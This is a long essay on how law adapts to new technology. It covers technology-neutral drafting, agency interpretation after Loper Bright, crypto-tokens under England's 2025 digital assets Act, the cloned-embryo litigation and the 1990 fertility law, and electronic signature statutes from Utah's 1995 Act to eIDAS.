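A fixed sunset is stronger, since the rule lapses unless the legislature acts. The US Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access until three years after its enactment. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The expiry dates forced legislators to return to the subject, but each time they faced an industry and millions of customers who had come to rely on the ban.

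The last technique is to specify who will interpret the law. The treaty that set up the World Trade Organization gives two of the organization's governing bodies "the exclusive authority to adopt interpretations" for all member states. Members may still struggle to reach a decision, because an interpretation needs a three-quarters majority. A domestic legislature can do something similar by giving an agency the power to define a term.

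### What US agencies can still decide

Bennett Moses relied on agencies both to write rules under powers the legislature expressly gives them, such as rules on vehicle stopping distances, and to settle what ambiguous statutes mean without an explicit instruction to do so. The *Chevron* doctrine supported this second, implied power. In the 1984 case behind it, the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency treat a whole factory as one "stationary source" of pollution. Courts afterwards deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute unless Congress had answered the precise question. Bennett Moses expected agency interpretation to settle most doubts about how agency-run statutes apply to new technology, and to do so faster than litigation.

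The regulation of broadband shows how much freedom *Chevron* gave agencies. A "telecommunications service" carries heavier duties than an "information service", and the 1996 definitions did not make clear which of the two broadband was. In 2005 the Supreme Court accepted the Federal Communications Commission's view that cable broadband was an information service. The agency reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 and as an information service again in 2017, although the wording of the definitions had not changed. The same federal appeals court upheld both classifications.

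The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by fishing companies to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's opinion but no longer have to accept it just because the text is ambiguous. In January 2025 another appeals court applied the decision, concluded that broadband is an information service, and struck down the agency's latest attempt to reclassify it. The Supreme Court further weakened the agency's control over telecoms law that year in *McLaughlin v. McKesson*.

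Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term or fill in details, and courts should then check only that the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. Bennett Moses's vehicle-safety agency could therefore still set stopping distances. But a US legislature can now rely less on an agency to keep a broad technology-neutral statute up to date if the statute does not specify who resolves its ambiguities. A court's reading may be more stable than an agency's, since it does not change with each president, but it is also harder to revise when the technology changes.

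### Crypto-tokens and the two kinds of property

The Law Commission of England and Wales, a public body that recommends law reforms, faced this choice when it considered crypto-tokens such as bitcoin. English law traditionally recognises two kinds of personal property. Things in possession are physical objects, such as a watch. Things in action are rights, such as debts, that people can enforce only through legal proceedings. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), Lord Justice Fry said that the law "knows no tertium quid", or third thing, between the two.

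The Law Commission's *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) explains why a crypto-token fits neither category. Nobody can physically hold one, but a thief can take it without any legal process, which is impossible with a debt, and it would still exist if the law ignored it. Whether tokens count as property matters because property rights hold against everyone, while a contractual right holds only against someone who has taken on the duty. If tokens are property, a court can freeze them during an ownership dispute, and an owner has stronger remedies against a person who takes them.

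Judges had already dealt with much of this problem. They had treated milk quotas and carbon emission allowances as property, although neither fitted the old categories well. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), the High Court held that cryptocurrencies were property and called it "fallacious" to assume that no property could exist outside the two categories. The Court of Appeal, and courts in at least 23 other decisions, affirmed or assumed that tokens could be property. Two law professors, David Fox and Louise Gullifer, told the Commission that lawyers had taken Fry's sentence out of context, since his reasoning depended on the bankruptcy statutes of the time.

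So there was barely a legal gap, but the case law was weaker than it looked from the number of decisions. Most concerned urgent interim orders, for which a claimant often needs only a good arguable case and the other side may not contest the point. In the Court of Appeal case, *Tulip Trading*, nobody had argued that bitcoin was not property. In an earlier decision, the Court of Appeal had also doubted that judges could recognise a third category on their own authority.

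The Law Commission therefore recommended a statute that would mostly confirm what judges were already doing. It expected the statute to save courts and litigants time on the preliminary question and give the market more confidence. Some judges had asked for legislation. Of the 66 respondents to the Commission's question about a third category, 41 agreed that the law should recognise one, 17 gave qualified or mixed answers and 7 disagreed.

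### A statute without a definition

The Commission refused to define what belongs in the new category. It thought the question was too complex and changeable, and feared that any boundary would be arbitrary. No statute defines things in possession or things in action either. The Commission called its approach "technology neutral" because the draft did not depend on a particular asset, network or protocol. Judges would use existing tests, such as whether outsiders can identify the thing and whether it has some permanence. They could also ask whether it is "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use prevents another's. Two people cannot play on the same Game Boy at once, but they can both read copies of the same computer file.

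The same Commission had chosen a more specific method for electronic trade documents, recommending a statute with set criteria. Parliament passed one in 2023. An electronic document that meets the criteria has the same legal status as its paper equivalent. The difference in method makes sense because electronic trade documents imitate paper documents that the law already recognises, while the designers of crypto-tokens deliberately avoided some features of physical objects.

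A respondent quoted in the Law Commission's *Responses to consultation on draft Bill digital assets as personal property* (2025) supported the narrow bill, fearing that a broader one would unsettle the law on information. The respondent contrasted the bill with a 2018 Bermudian statute, which defines a digital asset as "anything that exists in binary format and comes with the right to use it", followed by a list of inclusions. Those opening words would seem to cover an ordinary e-book. But the Centre for Scots Law's *Digital assets consultation response* (2024) called the bill's single operative clause a missed opportunity and warned that the category, left undefined, might become "a vague miscellany".

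One change of wording narrowed the bill. The first draft stated that a thing outside both categories "is capable of being" the object of property rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, respondents worried that this made everything capable of being property. The final text, in the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, therefore provides only that a thing "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights" simply by falling outside both categories. A phrase in brackets, kept from the first draft, includes things "digital or electronic in nature". The Commission had considered a reference to digital things legally unnecessary but helpful to readers, since tokens were the reason for the bill. The Act took effect on 2 December 2025, more than four years after the Commission's first call for evidence.

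### The American control test

US drafters gave much more detail. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that each state can enact, covers "controllable electronic records" and defines control by listing the powers a person must have. Under North Carolina's version, set out in the General Assembly's *Control of controllable electronic record*, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record. The person must also have the exclusive power to stop others from enjoying that benefit and to transfer control. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025), a bulletin for Illinois lawyers, gives the power to spend a bitcoin as an example of such a benefit.

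This is a functional definition. It doesn't mention blockchains, so a different system that gave people the same powers would qualify. The drafters still assumed that exclusive control is what matters, and they had to add that a power can count as exclusive even when two people share it, as the holders of some crypto wallets do.

Article 12's complexity does settle some questions for commercial parties. It protects a buyer who pays for a token in good faith, obtains control and has no notice of anyone else's claim to it. The English Act contains no such rule. The Law Commission supported one but left it to the courts. It also recommended that a panel of experts explain the meaning of control in non-binding guidance, which can be changed without legislation. A panel chaired by Lord Justice Zacaroli has since produced a report on how people control digital assets in practice (Mondaq, *UK Jurisdiction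 Taskforce publishes report on control of digital assets*).

### The first cases

In January 2026 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Lakeman* (Popplewell, 2026) that "gold pieces" in the online game Old School RuneScape were property under the Theft Act 1968, and so could be stolen from players. The Supreme Court then refused permission to appeal (Wiggin, *From loot to litigation*, 2026). The Law Commission had listed "certain in-game assets" as usually falling outside its third category of property. But the barrister Vora, in *Three Months On* (2026), notes that the judges found the gold pieces rivalrous, while limiting their decision to criminal law. *Digital property law risks overreach after 2025 Act*, in the Solicitors Journal, warns of the danger of stretching property too far. The case shows how quickly an undefined category can attract borderline claims, although the court was applying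 a 1968 statute.

A High Court case two months later tested the new Act more directly. A man alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to obtain the 24-word phrase that protected his bitcoin, and had then taken about 2,323 bitcoin, worth at least £160 million. She denied involvement. Her lawyers conceded that bitcoin is property (Cotter, *Yuen v Li*, 2026). *Third class stamp*, by the law firm Travers Smith, credits the Act with making debate on that point unnecessary. But litigants had often accepted the point before the Act, so the concession is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

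The dispute was about what follows from bitcoin being property. The husband sued for conversion, the usual civil claim against someone who wrongfully takes another person's goods, which requires no proof of dishonesty. The House of Lords had confined conversion to tangible things in *OBG v Allan* (2007). The husband's lawyers argued that the Act had changed the legal background and that judges could now extend the claim. Cotter held that the older decision still bound the High Court, and struck out the claims for conversion and trespass to goods. The husband could continue with other claims, including unjust enrichment and breach of confidence.

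The Law Commission had foreseen this result. It thought conversion would not apply to tokens and wanted judges to develop a similar remedy for them. It was especially concerned about a person who "burns" someone else's token by sending it to an address from which nobody can retrieve it. The wrongdoer gains nothing and has nothing to return, so the other remedies fail too.

Lawyers disagree about who will now fill this gap. Reed Smith's *English High Court rules on limits of tort law* predicts that extending conversion would most likely require a statute, whereas Stephenson Harwood's *Crypto and conversion* finds room in the judgment for courts to develop new protection. The Act settled a question that judges had largely answered already, but left the limit on conversion to the courts. Trial judges can perhaps create a separate remedy, but only the Supreme Court or Parliament can remove that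 limit.

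## Cloned embryos and the UK's 1990 fertility law

Cloned embryos were a harder problem for English judges than bitcoin. Judges could accept bitcoin as property without contradicting any statute, but an Act of Parliament already defined "embryo", and the definition seemed to leave clones out. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo in a laboratory without a licence from a specialist regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). In 2001 an anti-abortion group, the ProLife Alliance, argued in court that the Act did not apply to cloned embryos.

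### An embryo without fertilisation

In ordinary conception, a sperm fertilises an egg, and each supplies half of the DNA in the new embryo's nucleus. Cell nuclear replacement creates an embryo without sperm. A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, inserts the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell, and stimulates the egg to start dividing. The resulting embryo is almost genetically identical to whoever supplied the body cell. Scientists in Scotland made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. With human cells, the method could in theory produce a baby (reproductive cloning) or stem cells that match a patient's body (therapeutic cloning).

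Two provisions of the 1990 Act might have covered the technique. The first was the definition of an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Read literally, this definition excludes an egg that no sperm has fertilised.

The second was a ban in section 3(3)(d), under which no licence could authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from elsewhere. *Never mind the law on cloning*, from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British fertility and genetics charity, explains that the drafters meant this to outlaw human cloning. But they described a different method from the one scientists later developed, which puts the new nucleus into an egg that is not yet an embryo.

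### Nine weeks outside the Act

Although the ProLife Alliance opposed embryo research, it wanted a court to declare cloned embryos unprotected. The legal scholar Emily Jackson, then a member of the HFEA, explains in PET's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that the ostensible aim was to send the legislation back to Parliament for a complete revision.

On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance in the High Court. According to the case summary *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, he held that the Act required fertilisation, which cloning did not involve. The ruling left both kinds of cloning legal and unregulated. *Phoney debate about cloning* (spiked, 2001) describes the alarm that followed, including talk that the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori might travel to Britain to implant cloned embryos in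 British women.

The government appealed and also introduced an emergency bill on 22 November, which became law on 4 December. The Department of Health noted that ministers had already promised to ban reproductive cloning by statute. The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* created a single offence, which was to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum sentence was ten years in prison.

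Despite its title, the Act did not mention cloning in the offence. The offence would also have covered an embryo from an egg induced to divide without sperm or a transferred nucleus. But it applied only to implantation. Laboratories could still create, store and experiment on cloned embryos without a licence, and the 1990 Act's 14-day limit on embryo research did not apply.

The Court of Appeal closed that gap on 18 January 2002, when it unanimously overturned Crane's ruling. The health minister Yvette Cooper told Parliament that the 1990 Act therefore governed cloned embryos and that the HFEA regulated them (Hansard, 2002). The Alliance then appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

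### How Lord Bingham read the definition

The Lords dismissed the Alliance's appeal on 13 March 2003. In the passages reproduced in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham explained purposive interpretation, which means reading a statute in light of its purpose. He reasoned that Parliament passes a statute to make some change or deal with some problem, so a court should read a disputed phrase in the context of the whole Act, and the Act in the context of the events that led to it. If judges read every phrase literally, drafters would have to provide for every possible contingency, and judges might still frustrate Parliament's aim.

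He next considered how old words apply to new inventions. A word can keep its meaning and still cover something that did not exist when Parliament used it. In the 1970s, for example, a judge held that a tape recording was a "document" under the rules of court, reasoning that a main function of a document is to supply information.

Bingham took his test for how far a court may go from *Royal College of Nursing v DHSS* (1981). The Abortion Act 1967 allowed a "registered medical practitioner" to end a pregnancy. Under a method developed later, a nurse pumped fluid into the womb while the supervising doctor was on call but perhaps not in the room. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the Act covered this. Lord Wilberforce dissented, but Bingham adopted his account of the principles.

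In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue*, UK Supreme Court judges Hamblen and Burrows (2023) quote that account in full. Wilberforce accepted that courts may apply an Act to new facts if those facts belong to "the same genus of facts" as those Parliament had addressed, or if the Act has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. Courts should be less willing to extend an Act that Parliament designed to be restrictive, and much less willing if the new subject is "different in kind or dimension". They may never fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done had it known the facts.

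Bingham thought cloned embryos passed this test. Parliament had passed the 1990 Act to protect live human embryos created outside the body. It knew of only one way to create them, so it had not been choosing between methods. An embryo made by cell nuclear replacement is also alive and human, so it belongs to the same genus and is not different in kind. It was hard to say whether the Act was restrictive, because it permitted some research but limited a freedom scientists had previously enjoyed. But leaving cloned embryos unregulated would plainly have defeated the Act's purpose.

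The Lords held that the remaining words, "where fertilisation is complete", specified when the Act's protection began, not which embryos it protected. The original text gives this reading some support, because the next paragraph of the Act extended it to eggs "in the process of fertilisation" and added that fertilisation was not complete until a two-cell zygote appeared. The drafter was evidently trying to separate an earlier stage of development from a later one.

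The Alliance also argued that, even if the Act applied, section 3(3)(d) prohibited the technique. The Lords rejected this too, so the HFEA could license cloning for research.

### Interpretation or rewriting

In PET's *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, Bruno Quintavalle, the Alliance's director, attacked the decision as an "interpretative stratagem" that avoided a parliamentary vote. Part of his objection is hard to answer, because a rule about when fertilisation is complete cannot fix the starting point for an embryo that never undergoes fertilisation. The Act's 14-day period had a similar defect, since it started "when the gametes are mixed", and cloning does not mix egg and sperm. In practice the Lords applied only the words "live human embryo" to clones and disregarded the rest of the definition. They also widened the scope of a criminal offence.

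PET's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law* reports that Lord Phillips, in the Court of Appeal, said Parliament would certainly have included the technique if it had known of it in 1990. This comes close to the question that Wilberforce ruled out. Jackson observes that the Court of Appeal admitted to straining the Act's language, while the Lords did not. The Lords relied instead on the argument that Parliament had *not* intended to distinguish between methods of creating embryos. That argument is safer but weak, because a Parliament that never thought about other methods had no intention to include them either.

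Critics can also point out that the Lords treated the two provisions differently. They read the definition of an embryo according to its purpose, but did not extend the ban on nuclear replacement, even though its drafters had wanted to stop human cloning. The judges had a reason based on the wording of the ban, since an unfertilised egg is not "a cell of an embryo". But a similarly literal reading of the definition would have led to Crane's result.

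The best defence of the Law Lords' decision is that the alternative reading fitted the Act worse. It could have left one embryo strictly controlled and another of the same kind, in the same laboratory, entirely unregulated. Therapeutic cloning had also featured heavily in parliamentary debates before the Commons in December 2000 and the House of Lords in January 2001 approved regulations that widened the permitted purposes of embryo research. Parliament also remained free to reverse the judges' decision.

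The courts also could not have left the matter to Parliament. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003) calls courts a "default forum" because legislators may stay passive but judges must decide the case before them. In the terms of Bennett Moses's later classification, Crane found the definition clear but underinclusive, whereas the Lords found its meaning uncertain and settled it. Whether there was a legal gap therefore depended on how a judge read statutes.

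Purposive interpretation is therefore an unpredictable way to close a gap, as the 2023 newspaper case shows. British law exempted newspapers from value added tax, and the publisher of *The Times* argued that the exemption covered its digital editions from 2010 to 2016. A tribunal had found that readers regarded the digital editions as fundamentally the same as the printed paper. Hamblen and Burrows applied Wilberforce's test and still rejected the claim. In 1975, the relevant date under EU tax law, a newspaper was a printed object that people could read without owning a device. EU law also required courts to interpret such exemptions strictly.

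The purpose of the tax exemption did little to support the publisher's case. The exemption was meant to promote literacy and informed debate, but a rolling online news service also does that without being considered a newspaper. The purpose of the 1990 Act pointed to a much better defined class, live human embryos outside the body. Lord Leggatt, who agreed with the result in the newspaper case, thought the general presumption that statutes are "always speaking" too broad to be meaningful. The tax rule had to be changed by legislation, and digital editions became exempt in May 2020.

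### The 2008 redraft

Parliament revised the 1990 Act in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 and accepted the Lords' result. The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", excluding mixtures of human and animal material, which have their own rules. The definition also covers an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". The 14-day limit now runs from the start of the process that creates the embryo, so it can also be applied to cloned embryos.

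The 2008 Act also allows ministers to make regulations that extend the words "embryo", "eggs", "sperm" and "gametes" to cover other things if this seems necessary or desirable "in the light of developments in science or medicine".

Parliament took a stricter approach to reproduction in the 2008 Act. The emergency Act of 2001 had prohibited one dangerous use and allowed the rest, whereas the 2008 Act lets a clinic place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. The embryo must come from a permitted egg and permitted sperm, with no altered DNA in its cells and no cells added from elsewhere. A cloned embryo fails because no sperm fertilised the egg. These provisions made the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* redundant, and its repeal took effect on 1 October 2009.

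A closed list of this kind bars new techniques until someone adds them. Ministers can add techniques by regulation only for treatments that prevent a mother from passing on serious mitochondrial disease. These treatments combine the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Ministers used this power in 2015, after votes in both Houses of Parliament.

### Embryo models

Scientists can now use human stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble early embryos. They hope to use these stem-cell-based embryo models to study miscarriage, infertility and the safety of medicines in pregnancy. Fleischer (2024) reports in *‘No nameless horrors’*, a prize-winning essay for the Bar Council, that some models have developed a heartbeat and traces of blood. Fleischer adds that the models do not currently count as embryos under the 1990 Act, partly because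 they differ physically from embryos.

The 2008 wording leaves it unclear whether the Act covers embryo models made from stem cells. Its drafters removed the assumption that every embryo comes from fertilisation, but the extension to "any other process" still refers to an egg, which these models don't start from. Coverage therefore depends on whether a model is itself "a live human embryo", a term the Act doesn't explain. Under the reasoning in *Quintavalle*, the way a model is made should not matter. If one became equivalent to an embryo, a court could hold that it was one and that its maker had needed a licence all along, but nobody knows how close the resemblance would have to be.

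Australia's statute defines an embryo more broadly, covering an entity from any process that "initiates organised development" and gives it the potential to reach roughly the 14-day stage. After researchers at Monash University reported an embryo model made from reprogrammed skin cells in 2021, the national licensing committee classed it as an embryo. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, wrote in a June 2026 briefing that this interpretation had effectively halted such research in Australia. In the Council's view, a functional definition that anticipated new methods had become overinclusive.

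In Britain, the Council said, research on models falls outside existing regulation, though PET and Cambridge Reproduction published a voluntary code for it in 2024. The Council proposed three amendments to the 1990 Act:

- Parliament should state that models and embryos are distinct for regulatory purposes.
- It should prohibit certain uses outright, such as implanting a model in a person or animal for reproduction.
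- It should create a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials can try out forms of oversight suited to the risks.

Fleischer argues for the opposite course, bringing models under the 1990 Act. The Council's first amendment would be a technology-specific exclusion and would protect scientists from a surprise like the one in Australia. But a permanent legal distinction would be harder to defend if models came to match embryos, or to feel pain, which the Council itself treats as a possibility. Which features matter is partly an ethical question, and Starr (2026) reports in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed a framework for answering it.

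Ministers could use the delegated power from 2008 to add embryo models to the definition of an embryo, which would subject them to the full licensing regime. They could not use it to exclude models or design lighter rules for them, so the Council's plan needs a new Act. In a parliamentary answer in July 2025, the health minister Baroness Merron said the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate models (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025).

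### Lab-grown eggs and sperm

Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, called in vitro-derived gametes, raise a different legal problem. They might let people who produce no eggs or sperm have genetically related children, and let same-sex couples have children related to both partners. Researchers have produced mice with two biological fathers, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites a prediction that viable human in vitro-derived gametes are about seven years away.

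The existing law already bars clinics from using lab-grown eggs or sperm to start a pregnancy, because permitted eggs must come from a woman's ovaries and permitted sperm from a man's testes. Ministers can make exceptions only for mitochondrial disease, so anyone who wants to offer the treatment will have to persuade Parliament to change a clear rule. The Council asks the government to start considering now the conditions under which it might allow these eggs and sperm.

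### What else has aged

Other parts of the 1990 Act have become dated even though their meaning is clear. When Parliament set the 14-day limit, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. Laboratories now destroy embryos by day 14 because the law requires it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) found a strong case for extending the limit to at most 30 days, under strict conditions.

The regulator's complaints mostly concern the business of fertility treatment. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, the HFEA says that much of the Act remains fit for purpose. But licences under the Act cover physical premises, and some companies now sell fertility services online, leaving only steps such as egg collection to a licensed clinic. One of these companies, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA wants a broad definition of fertility services that covers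 those sold online as well as those provided in clinics. It also wants an explicit duty to protect patients and the power to fine clinics. Without fines, it may have to either tolerate a breach or suspend a licence.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority published these proposals in 2023. In January 2026 ministers said they were still discussing the Authority's priorities with it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026). In 2001, Parliament had taken 19 days to legislate, after a court ruled against the government and the press raised the prospect of cloned babies.

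## Electronic signatures: Utah's 1995 law and its technology-neutral rivals

The British drafters of 1990 described one way of making an embryo because they knew of no other. When Utah passed its electronic signature law in 1995, people could already sign electronically in several ways, but the legislature wrote the law for one of them. Other lawmakers soon addressed the same problem in technology-neutral terms, so the results can be compared.

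### Whether the law required ink

Many old statutes require a "writing" or a "signature". The English Statute of Frauds of 1677, which American states copied, made some contracts, such as sales of land, unenforceable without a signed document. Someone who agreed to such a contract by email might therefore try to escape it. Bennett Moses notes that once businesses began to use computers, lawyers were asking whether computer data could be a "writing".

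Courts had answered similar questions about earlier machines. In 1869 New Hampshire's highest court accepted a contract made by telegram, reasoning that it made no difference whether the operator used a steel pen or "a copper wire a thousand miles long". A federal court in California accepted teletype messages in 1948, and in the mid-1990s an English judge accepted a faxed signature on a creditor's voting form. Under US contract law, whether a mark counts as a signature depends mainly on intention. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, quotes the standard definition of a signature as "any symbol made or adopted with an intention, actual or apparent, to authenticate" a document. A thumbprint, a rubber stamp or an arbitrary code can qualify.

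In 1996 New York's highest court held that a sender's name automatically printed by a fax machine on every page was not a signature, because programming the machine did not show an intention to authenticate that particular document. No court had yet ruled on a cryptographic signature, so some doubt remained, but the legal gap was narrow. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) quotes a member of the American Bar Association committee that had worked with Utah's drafters as saying that most of the committee thought legislation like Utah's "simply unnecessary".

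### How a digital signature works

An electronic signature can be a typed name, a click or a scanned handwritten signature. A digital signature, in the usual legal sense, is a kind of electronic signature that uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to anyone. To sign a document, the signer's software reduces it to a short "fingerprint" and encrypts the fingerprint with the private key. The recipient's software decrypts the fingerprint with the public key and calculates a new one from the document. If the two match, someone with the private key signed this exact text.

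The match doesn't show who that person was. A forger could create a key pair and publish the public key under Alice's name. A certification authority deals with this by checking Alice's identity and issuing a certificate linking her to her public key. Users also need an up-to-date list of cancelled certificates, in case a thief obtains a private key.

### What Utah enacted

Utah's Digital Signature Act became law in March 1995, and the legislature rewrote much of it a year later. Biddle describes a licensing system under which a state agency would certify and supervise certification authorities. To get a licence, an authority needed competent staff, secure equipment and a financial guarantee, and normally had to undergo a yearly audit. The first version reserved licences for lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and some public bodies, but the 1996 amendments dropped that restriction.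 One stated purpose of the Act was to give legal effect to standards such as X.509, a technical format for certificates.

Under the Act, a digital signature backed by a licensed authority's certificate satisfied legal signature requirements if the signer meant to sign and the recipient knew of no problem with the key. The document also counted as written. In a dispute, the court had to presume that the person named in the certificate had signed and had intended to do so. Licensing was voluntary for authorities. The Act favoured digital signatures but did not ban other kinds, which it left to existing law.

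The Act distributed the risks unevenly. An authority that followed the rules owed nothing for a forged signature. If it certified something false, its liability was capped at an amount stated in the certificate and excluded lost profits. Users had to take reasonable care of their private keys, and their liability had no cap. Biddle objected that consumers faced potentially unlimited losses and would struggle to prove that someone else had used their key. *Utah's PKI experiment* (Udell, 2002) points out that online shoppers who paid by credit card were much better protected, since they were liable for at most $50 of fraud. Winn compares presumptions like Utah's to the medieval English law of seals, which could bind people to a document even if someone else had used their seal without permission.

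### From model statute to repeal

Other legislatures used Utah's Act as a model before anyone had shown that it worked. By April 1996, according to Biddle, at least nine states had passed or actively considered digital signature laws, and five had bills modelled directly on Utah's. Froomkin (1996) reported in *The Essential Role of Trusted Third Parties in Electronic Commerce* that no one had yet qualified for the Act's protection from liability.

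In 2000 the state tried to create demand for digital signatures by hiring Digital Signature Trust, an affiliate of a local bank, to offer certificates to residents for about $15. The Associated Press reported in *West at the forefront of an electronic government* that officials were still working out where people would get the certificates and what they could do with them. Salt Lake City's courts already accepted digitally signed documents, and its district attorney filed warrants online. That year, the bill *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (Utah Legislature, 2000) changed "shall" to "may", so the state agency no longer had to act as a certification authority.

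Windley (2005), Utah's former chief information officer, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* that the Act was not in use by December 2005. Minutes from the Utah Legislature (2006) show that a House committee unanimously backed its repeal the next month. The repeal took effect on 1 May 2006. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, Utah repealed the Act because it conflicted with newer, technology-neutral laws and because the technology had never caught on in the state.

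Washington's version took effect in 1998 and lasted much longer. Legislators voted without opposition to repeal it in 2019, when no licensed authority remained and there had been no activity for three years. A supporter of the repeal said the act was "once ahead of its time" but the private sector now did the job (Washington State Legislature, *Senate Bill Report HB 1908*, 2019).

### The neutral statutes

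The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a different approach in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a text that countries can adopt. Its tests are based on functional equivalence, meaning that an electronic method should serve the same purposes as the paper formality it replaces. An electronic message counts as writing if people can access the information and use it later. A signing method meets a signature requirement if it identifies the signer, indicates the signer's approval of the content and is reliable enough for the message's purpose.

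The reliability condition inadvertently allowed a person who had undoubtedly signed to try to escape a contract by arguing that the method was too insecure. UNCITRAL therefore provided in a 2005 convention that a method also suffices if it has in fact identified the signer and shown the signer's intention.

UNCITRAL's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures added criteria for signatures that courts should normally treat as reliable. For example, the signer alone must control the means of signing, and later changes to the signature must be detectable. These criteria closely match what public-key cryptography does, though they don't mention keys. According to the official guide, quoted in Thompson's *The Neutralization of Harmony* (2012), the drafters thought it useful to focus on "the functions typical of PKI", or public key infrastructure. So a functional definition can start out as a description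 of one product. Thompson rejects technological neutrality as a general principle, partly because it is unclear what a law would describe if it left out even the functions of the technology.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model for state laws, defines an electronic signature as a "sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to or associates with a record and adopts with the intent to sign. It has no reliability test. Utah's version, the Utah Code's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts* (2000), prohibits denying a signature legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form". Windley's *UETA and Digital Signatures* (2003) reported that 41 states had adopted UETA by December 2002, and observed that clicking "agree" on a website now had the same effect as signing a paper contract.

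Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. The official text, published by govinfo as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, contains a similar rule of validity for interstate and foreign commerce. States can replace that rule by adopting UETA or by setting alternative requirements. The provision on state law bars alternative requirements that "accord greater legal status or effect to" a "specific technology or technical specification". Utah's presumptions in favour of licensed digital signatures were this kind of preference.

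Neutral wording soon covered uses that Utah's legislators had not had in mind. In *Anderson v. Bell* (2010), the state's Supreme Court extended the neutral rule, as Birnhack would predict, holding that electronic signatures could count on a petition to put an independent candidate on the ballot. The legislature then narrowed the rule with an exception that names a technology. Utah Statutes' *Electronic signatures prohibited* (2024) bars electronic signatures from petitions for ballot measures, new parties and candidates, except under a separate procedure for ballot measures and candidates. Statford (2013), in *Digital Democracy*, urged the legislature to reconsider, because electronic signatures make it easier for citizens to take part in politics.

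### Who clicked?

Technology-neutral statutes allow a click to count as a signature, but someone may still have to prove who clicked. Under UETA, a signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any way it can. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros.* (2014), a California employer produced an arbitration agreement with an electronic signature in an employee's name, but the employee did not remember signing it. A manager stated that the employee had signed but did not explain how the company knew, so the appeal court refused to enforce the agreement.

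Windley complained in 2003 that UETA had turned the signature from a unique object into almost any event on a screen. Many technologists had hoped that signing would depend on a secure digital identity, but UETA made that unnecessary. Windley and Udell both suggested that states could issue digital credentials along with driving licences. Utah returned to the idea in 2023 with a law ordering a pilot programme for verifiable digital credentials, as the National Notary Association's *UT House Bill 470* describes.

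But Utah's first law did not solve the problem of identity either. Winn points out that a private key stored on a computer behind a password is no safer than the password. If someone else uses the key, the signature still looks valid. Utah's Act presumed that the named person had signed, whereas UETA leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to enforce the signature. UETA gives businesses less certainty, but it is fairer to a person whose key or password has been stolen.

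Winn defends UETA's lack of security requirements on the grounds that businesses can agree on their own methods, and decide who pays for fraud, faster than legislatures can. That argument is persuasive for companies that deal with each other regularly, but consumers usually have to accept whatever method and terms a website offers.

### Europe's two tiers

The European Union tried to combine both models. Its 1999 Directive prohibited courts from rejecting a signature just because it was electronic. It also created a higher tier, later called the qualified electronic signature, with the same legal effect as a handwritten one. That tier required a secure device, in practice often a smart card, and a certificate that met detailed requirements. The Directive mentioned public and private cryptographic keys only as examples, but its requirements for the higher tier fitted that technology closely.

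Few people used the higher tier. In 2006 the European Commission reported that demand had been much lower than expected. It blamed the economic incentives of banks and other service providers, which preferred signing systems that worked only for their own customers and had little reason to pay for one that worked everywhere.

The eIDAS Regulation, which replaced the Directive in 2016, kept the two tiers but relaxed an outdated requirement. The Directive had required a means of signing that signers could keep under their sole control, which suggested a physical device such as a smart card. The Regulation requires only that signers can use the means of signing under their sole control "with a high level of confidence". This makes it easier for a company to store a customer's signing key on its own server and let the customer sign by phone.

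eIDAS also required governments to recognise each other's electronic identity schemes, with modest results. In 2021 the Commission found that 14 member states had registered a scheme, giving 59% of EU residents access to one they could use across borders. Only 14% of key public service providers accepted such identities from other countries.

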